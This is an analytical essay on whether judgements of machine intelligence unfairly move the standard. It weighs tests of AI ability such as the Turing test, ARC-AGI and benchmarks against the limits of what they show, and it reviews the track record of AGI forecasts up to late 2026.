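The strongest form of the charge compares today's machines with the standards people set before any machine could meet them. Computers have beaten the world chess champion, and they do the other jobs on Shannon's 1950 list, such as translation. Ordinary judges cannot reliably tell the best language models from people in a short typed conversation. Someone from 1950 who tried one of these models would probably say that the thinking machine had arrived. On this view, we hesitate to say so only because the achievements came one at a time and we got used to each.

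This is a serious argument, but machines have not met every standard of 1950. Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quoted, would accept that a machine equalled a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson set this condition in 1949, so he did not invent it to explain away a later success. Turing objected that nobody could check it, since the only way to be sure that a machine feels anything is to be the machine.

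People who make this charge also treat the critics as one person who keeps changing his mind. Jefferson and Michael Polanyi thought chess an unimpressive test before any computer could play it, so they did not move the standard when computers became good at it. Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind about chess. To show that the standard moved, one has to find people like him, who accepted a test beforehand and rejected it later, and then ask whether they had a good reason.

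### The 2026 Comment in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published the Comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear" by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments). Their starting definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, was a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

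They looked for both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field). Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they sorted the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
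| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed, and few people meet it |

Chen and his co-authors also wrote that a system does not have to be free of error, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass people to have general intelligence. They thought it did not need a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They also did not require it to set its own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

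Their main argument was that critics who ask more of machines than of people must, in fairness, explain why. We judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, never by looking inside their heads, and we call them intelligent on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his co-authors had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, but then called it biased to count human abilities that need a body. This report avoids that problem by limiting the definition to intellectual tasks, but someone still has to decide whether finding one's way around an unfamiliar building is an intellectual task.

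### The published replies

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later replied briefly in *Nature* and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They agree that the standard has moved, but say that it moved down. Artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and some people now use the term for high scores on well-known tests. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do.

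Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, so comparing only the verdicts would have missed how they differed. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. The definition in the Comment is about as demanding as the older ones, so the disagreement is about whether exams and conversations are enough to show that a system meets it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That figure depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

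The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, rejected the comparison with people altogether. He argued that we do not fully know how the human mind works, but we do know that engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text. He thought this was enough to explain what the models do, without assuming that they understand anything. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that this known mechanism could not fully explain.

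No machine could meet that condition, because any computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The same is presumably true of a brain, so if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people would no longer count as intelligent under this rule. Vannacci also overstates how much is known. The training objective of a language model is public, but as Leon Bergen told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful".

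### When a pass is evidence

Construct validity gives critics a better argument. A test is good evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would be unlikely to pass. One can express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of passing with the ability) / (chance of passing without it).

A pass is strong evidence of the ability if the ratio is well above 1, and no evidence if the ratio is 1.

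The table applies this to chess, using invented figures. Of 1,000 machines built to challenge the world champion, 50 have general ability and 950 are narrow systems. In the 1950s many researchers assumed that a narrow system had almost no chance of winning, but by the 1990s it was clear that brute-force search on a fast enough computer would be enough to win.

| | Before brute force was known to suffice | Afterwards |
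|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with general ability | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of winning without it | 2% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 1 |
| Winners with general ability | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Winners without it | 19 of 950 | 760 of 950 |
| Share of winners with general ability | 68% | 5% |

A win raises the probability that a machine has general ability from 5 to 68 per cent under the earlier assumption, but leaves it at 5 per cent under the later one. The assumptions differ because people have since learned that a machine can win at chess without general ability. Someone could therefore reasonably have been impressed by the idea of a machine chess champion in 1958 and unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997.

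The ratio can even fall below 1. Language models are the most general systems available, and they lose badly to ordinary chess engines. If general systems have a 10 per cent chance of beating the champion and chess engines have a 90 per cent chance, a win lowers the probability that the winner has general ability from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

Human abilities, by contrast, tend to go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. One good result is therefore some evidence about a person's other abilities, though chess skill is only weakly linked to them.

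Machines show this pattern less reliably. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant fact that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small, and found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Newer models may cope better, but a child who could solve the original problem would usually solve the altered one too.

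### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet thinks the AI effect involves confusing intelligence with its products. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. In a chess program, much of the intelligence belongs to the programmers who worked out how to write it. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

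He therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system learns. His definition has four main terms:

- The scope is the range of tasks on which one compares systems.
- Priors are what a system has before it starts learning, including knowledge its builders put in.
- Experience is the information it gets from practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from what the priors and practice prepared it for.

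For a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over the tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 12. Both start with priors of 2, but one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 58. Their scores are 12/(2 + 4) = 2 and 12/(2 + 58) = 0.2, so the faster learner counts as ten times as intelligent on this task. An ordinary skill test would give them the same mark, and a developer can reach almost any level of skill on such a test with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

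Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those met before.

| Degree | What a system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases settled in advance | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations in a group of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen |
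| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many fields | People |

To judge these degrees fairly, a tester has to ask what was new to the developer as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer had already worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the program, so the puzzles tested his ability more than the program's.

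*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it, and it may be right. Chen and his co-authors argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up Go, most of us would expect the faster learner to get good sooner, and the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks is part of general ability.

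The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure exactly how much relevant knowledge a language model starts with. Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles limited to ideas that people have from early childhood. The ARC-AGI tests descend from it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

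### Benchmarks that claim to be general

One possible solution to this problem is to test many tasks at once. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two well-known attempts: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing object recognition, and GLUE, a set of English exercises for testing language understanding. Researchers treated high scores on both as progress towards general abilities.

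Neither GLUE nor ImageNet was based on a theory of the ability it was meant to measure. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. All the tasks used single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet took its categories from an existing dictionary database. In its 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. A program could therefore do well on ImageNet and still fail to recognise everyday objects in China and India.

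Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a children's story that is supposed to hold everything in the world. It has a carrot room and a hall of small things, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Adding more tests, like adding more rooms, would not solve the problem. They recommend that researchers use benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and study broader abilities by analysing errors, setting deliberately awkward questions and removing parts of a system to see what each one contributes.

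Their criticism of ImageNet and GLUE is convincing, but they go too far in claiming that no benchmark can measure a general ability. Every test is finite, including a driving test, which covers a few roads in less than an hour. Its result is still useful because the learner did not choose the route and could not memorise every road. A sample of tasks can likewise be good evidence of a general ability if it is broad, fairly drawn and unknown to the developers.

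### How a target weakens a test

A test often stops measuring an ability once people start trying to pass it. At first, a high score usually reflects the ability, because nobody has looked for another way to get one. Once money and reputation depend on the score, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve the ability. This raises the chance of passing without the ability, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

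Leaked questions are the simplest case. Suppose a model can solve half the problems it has never seen, but 60 per cent of a test's questions were in its training data and it has memorized all their answers. It will get 60 points out of 100 from the leaked questions and 20 from the rest, for a total of 80. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

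A model trained on much of the internet will pick up test questions by accident. Some developers cheat, as the Chinese company Baidu did on ImageNet. Others, without cheating, build a system only for the test. Chollet observes that winning entries in machine-learning competitions are often so specialised that they cannot handle real versions of the same problem. Chess programs became specialised in the same way when programmers competed to win tournaments.

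### Telling a justified revision from an evasion

Scientists routinely revise their instruments. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that it makes no sense to fix a single benchmark permanently for an empirical question, because people need more sensitive tests as they learn more. But someone who refused to accept a result could give the same reason for changing the test.

A person who rejects a pass is claiming, in effect, that machines can pass without the ability more easily than people had thought. If the claim is serious, that person should be able to do four things:

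1. Name the missing ability in terms that a machine could satisfy.
2. Show how a machine passed, or could pass, without it.
3. Propose another test of that ability and say what would count as a pass, before machines have taken it.
4. Hold people to the same standard.

Replacing a test that has become too easy is different from moving the standard. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam because language models were scoring above 90 per cent on a popular older test, which could no longer separate good models from better ones. A harder exam fixes that problem without changing what counts as knowledge, but it does not test abilities that exams leave out.

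#### Chess

Observers were largely justified in revising their view of chess as a test. Newell, Shaw and Simon had allowed in 1958 that a machine might win by a trick, and by 1997 it was clear that Deep Blue's method did not carry over to other subjects. The article on the Dr. Dobb's website had also named the next challenges, such as robotics, three years before the match.

The critics did less well on the third criterion, because nobody had agreed on tests with pass marks for those challenges. Hofstadter's revision was only partly justified. He was right that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence. But he also demoted chess for lacking the emotional depth of music, and he did not say how a machine could show that depth.

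#### The Turing test

Many objections to the Turing test, including the ELIZA effect and Block's look-up table, were decades old when language models began to pass it. The experiments then showed that a machine could do better on the test without becoming more capable, as GPT-4.5 did when given a persona. That is a good reason not to treat a five-minute chat as proof of general ability.

Some critics also proposed stricter versions, with longer conversations and better-motivated judges. They should give some weight to a pass on these versions. The Finnish researchers set a good example by registering their prediction in advance and then reporting that it was wrong. Someone who asks for a longer test after every pass, without ever saying how long is enough, is evading the result.

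#### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, wrote in 2019 that his original puzzles could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Now that a model scores almost perfectly on a successor to those puzzles, supporters of Astra can fairly ask why this is not enough.

ARC Prize has a reasonable answer. It had defined general intelligence much more broadly than success at one set of games, and any practice on similar games during training would make Astra's learning look more efficient than it was. To complete its case, ARC Prize needs to set a test of the abilities the games leave out, with a pass mark, before a model succeeds at them.

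However, its definition, which covers every skill that people can learn, is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion. No individual learns all these skills efficiently, because people differ in what they find easy. Chen and his co-authors are right that a machine should not have to match the best person in every field to count as human-level. A fairer standard would compare the machine with a typical adult on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

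### Whether the method matters

Even with perfect tests, people would disagree about whether it matters how a machine gets its results. Chen and his co-authors think behaviour is enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying at Daily Nous, repeated Block's argument about a look-up table and added that it is reasonable to ask where behaviour comes from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after hearing that a factory is making convincing imitations.

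Maudlin's point about evidence is strong, because we see only a small part of what a system can do, and knowing its method helps us predict the rest. Two calculators may give the same answer to every sum anyone has tried, but if one looks up its answers in a table, it will fail on any sum the table doesn't include.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds this idea into a definition. A system knows a subject if the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit while the system stays the same size. A multiplication table for two-digit numbers needs about 10,000 entries and one for three-digit numbers about a million, but the method of long multiplication stays the same. The definition rules out look-up tables without requiring a machine to work as a person does. But it applies to one subject at a time, so a narrow system could satisfy it.

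A machine that did as well as people on every intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones, would have human-level intelligence in the sense used here, whatever method it used. Jefferson would still deny that it thought, and no test of performance could prove him wrong.

A more practical disagreement is over whether the resources a machine uses should count. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected that language models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggested comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. He likened ignoring this difference to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that "we achieved flight". An employer, however, may not care how much energy a machine uses if it does the work at an acceptable price. Forecasters of human-level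 intelligence should therefore state whether cost counts, since a machine that matches a person at a thousand times the expense would meet the forecast only if cost is ignored.

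## What the early failures imply for later forecasts

Skeptics often argue that we should discount experts who expect human-level AI soon, because experts in the 1960s expected it within a generation and were wrong. This argument is sound only if today's forecasters share whatever made the early ones wrong, and if experts have usually been too optimistic.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to show that expertise did not help in forecasting AI. It used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with the future of AI, had collected from literature going back to 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's.

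Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50 per cent year if a forecaster gave one. If a forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it. These simple rules can distort a forecast. They would turn John McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" into the year 2229, although his range mainly expressed how uncertain he was.

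The resulting dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which appeared in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). Expert and non-expert forecasts looked almost identical, and so did the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

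There was reason to expect experts to forecast AI badly, because psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait that long to find out.

### The corrections by AI Impacts

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. This label was applied to 62 forecasts and covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each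 in both groups, and Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed article in *Life*, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by their work. AGI researchers in the table are people who work specifically on general systems.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
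| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although the revised collection has only 13 forecasts made since 2000 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. This does not show which group is right. AGI researchers may know more, but people who already think general AI is near also have more reason to work on it.

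AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the revised collection of 65 forecasts. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also questioned Armstrong's midpoints, because his rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though most speakers would mean much the same by both. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

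AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different problem with the resemblance between failed forecasts and the whole collection. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that it still did not exist by the end of 2010.

| Year of forecast | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
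|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

Forecasters favoured no particular distance, but three of the six failures are ten-year forecasts and only one is a thirty-year forecast. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter distances than the collection as a whole. If the distances are similar, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have chosen shorter ones than earlier forecasters did. The similarity is evidence that forecasting changed, though Armstrong and Sotala took it as a sign that people were repeating the old errors.

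AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. That counts somewhat against the later forecasts, since people who learn from events should change their expectations. But a constant distance can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving each year will always expect a 50 per cent chance of its arrival within about 23 years, until new evidence changes the 3 per cent.

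All six forecasts from before 1980 gave a shorter time to human-level AI than the collection's median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The 1972 survey of computer scientists, however, was not unusually optimistic compared with later surveys. Part of the difference between the survey and the individual forecasts may come from who chooses to make public forecasts. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, by roughly a decade.

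### How few forecasts the argument rests on

Muehlhauser found that the first AI scientists made only five of the 65 forecasts, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute's contractors had built the collection, and the institute had also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts, so Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

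The five failed early forecasts are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. Several of the forecasters knew each other and drew the same lesson from the same few programs, so one mistaken idea could have made all five wrong.

Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, one of which saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high.

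The popular claim that experts have always put human-level AI twenty years away is therefore wrong about most of the field's history.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts have also been too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in *Wired* that it would take about ten more years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

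Larger samples show errors in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2023 Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored their median dates and found that six milestones had come later than predicted and six earlier. The researchers also correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with different people. This time nine milestones came early and none came late. But none could yet have come late when Alexander scored the answers in 2023, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024. The size of the errors is better evidence than this count. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT met five of them within about three months, although the researchers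 had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for some milestones that machines had already reached, such as playing poker at championship level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The institute checked the probability each group had given to the eventual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

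| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four outcomes happening was about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent. They were not, since the same advances in language models helped with each, so the true chance was much higher, but the forecasts were still poor. A general distrust of technology does not explain the errors, because the same participants expected faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

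People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts that 421 volunteers made for the end of 2025. Half of the volunteers expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
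| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advance the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

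The volunteers were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest financial error was underestimating revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. So even people who expected very rapid progress did not consistently overestimate.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel also expected too little from language models on hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score on one such benchmark of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. However, it did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so its success rate on a much larger set could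 plausibly have been anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He judged that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and that AI experts, himself included, had underestimated it somewhat. He thought the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it slightly, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

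Benchmark forecasts are an unrepresentative sample of predictions about AI, because researchers tend to publish a new test when current models do badly on it but might soon improve, and developers then work to raise their scores. Surprisingly fast progress on such tests is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on the tests, but weaker evidence that they underestimated progress in other areas of AI.

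### What current forecasts rest on

In 1957 Simon and Newell had a few programs and no measured trend, and they gave no probabilities. Forecasters now have years of test results and surveys of hundreds of people, and they give probabilities that others can score. These methods are better, although each has weaknesses.

Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked one group when machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median answer was 2061. She asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2138. The questions mean almost the same thing, so the 77-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. Alexander found that between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' dates for the milestones became later by a median of three years, halfway between keeping the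 same dates and keeping the milestones the same number of years away.

The reasoning behind a forecast is easier to check when the forecast comes from an explicit model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a brain, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Her model gave even odds that such a system would exist by 2052, and two years later she moved her own estimate to 2040. Her approach resembles Turing's calculation of storage, but she gave ranges for the uncertain quantities and defended her assumption that computing power was the main obstacle.

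Armstrong and Sotala had identified that assumption as the crucial one. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can often predict grind, as when engineers estimate how fast chips will improve. Nobody can say when someone will have a new idea. A trend in computing power therefore yields a date for human-level AI only if no new insight is needed, and a forecaster has to argue for that separately.

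Scoring forecasters on short-term questions has not yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did well on short-term questions had views on the long-term risks similar to everyone else's. Among Epoch's volunteers, those who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Benchmark trends and the chess mistake

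Extending a benchmark trend resembles the 1994 extrapolation of chess ratings, and it often works. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend. But using an extended trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive also requires inferring general ability from a score, and the argument from chess failed at that step.

That inference is safer now than it was with chess, because the same language model can take tests in mathematics, programming and reading. A high average across many subjects is harder to get with one specialised method. But researchers still prefer tasks that a computer can mark, as they once preferred chess for its exact results. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench consists of clean problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model could therefore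 pass the benchmark without being able to do that research.

Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about human-level AI. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good proxy for the rest of the work, so better benchmark forecasts would not resolve it.

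Task length raises the same issue. The testing organisation METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

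A task that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours, is between five and six doublings beyond the Mythos figure. If a doubling takes four months, models will complete such tasks in about two years, and if it takes eight months, in about four. That uncertainty is modest. It is much harder to know whether a model that can finish a month-long programming task with a clear goal could also spend a month running a school or investigating a crime, where the goals change and nobody can mark the result automatically. Task length is a better proxy than chess, but it measures one kind of work, and forecasters would repeat the chess mistake if they assumed success in these other kinds without evidence from them.

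### Forecasts made in 2026

Recent forecasts still differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most precise definition, which is stricter than doing the work about as well as people do. AGI must be a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines that give 2050 as the expected date leave out this condition. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent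 implied by a median date gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in October he estimated two to three years, down from five to ten the previous December. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed a test: train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most people would fail this test, so passing it would require much more than human-level ability.

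Hassabis has access to unreleased research, but he also runs a company that sells AI, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' shorter-range forecasts took one to three times as long as predicted to come true. If the same were true of Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies over longer periods.

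His colleague Shane Legg, whom Kruel had interviewed, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in late November, according to Inc. Russia. The article links the change to a series of scientific results researchers had produced with AI, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The claimed proof had passed technical checks, but mathematicians had not yet absorbed it, and many of the other results still lacked independent review.

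The boldest detailed forecast is for a narrower event. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Such a system might still be unable to do many other jobs. They revised their forecast based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This estimate measures AI research more directly than a benchmark does, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

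| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 (80%) |
| Hassabis, October | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | None |
| *State of AI Report*, October | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | "Likely", if nobody deliberately slows progress much |
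| Legg, late November | AGI; Inc. Russia gives no definition | Before 2028 | 65% |

The *State of AI Report* is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who grades his own predictions a year later. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that of the previous year's ten predictions, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. Benaich has a strict rule that a prediction with several conditions is scored on all of them. The rule can't be applied to his "AGI 2027" prediction, because he set no conditions for it. If someone announces AGI next year, he and his critics will have to agree on what he predicted before they can grade it.
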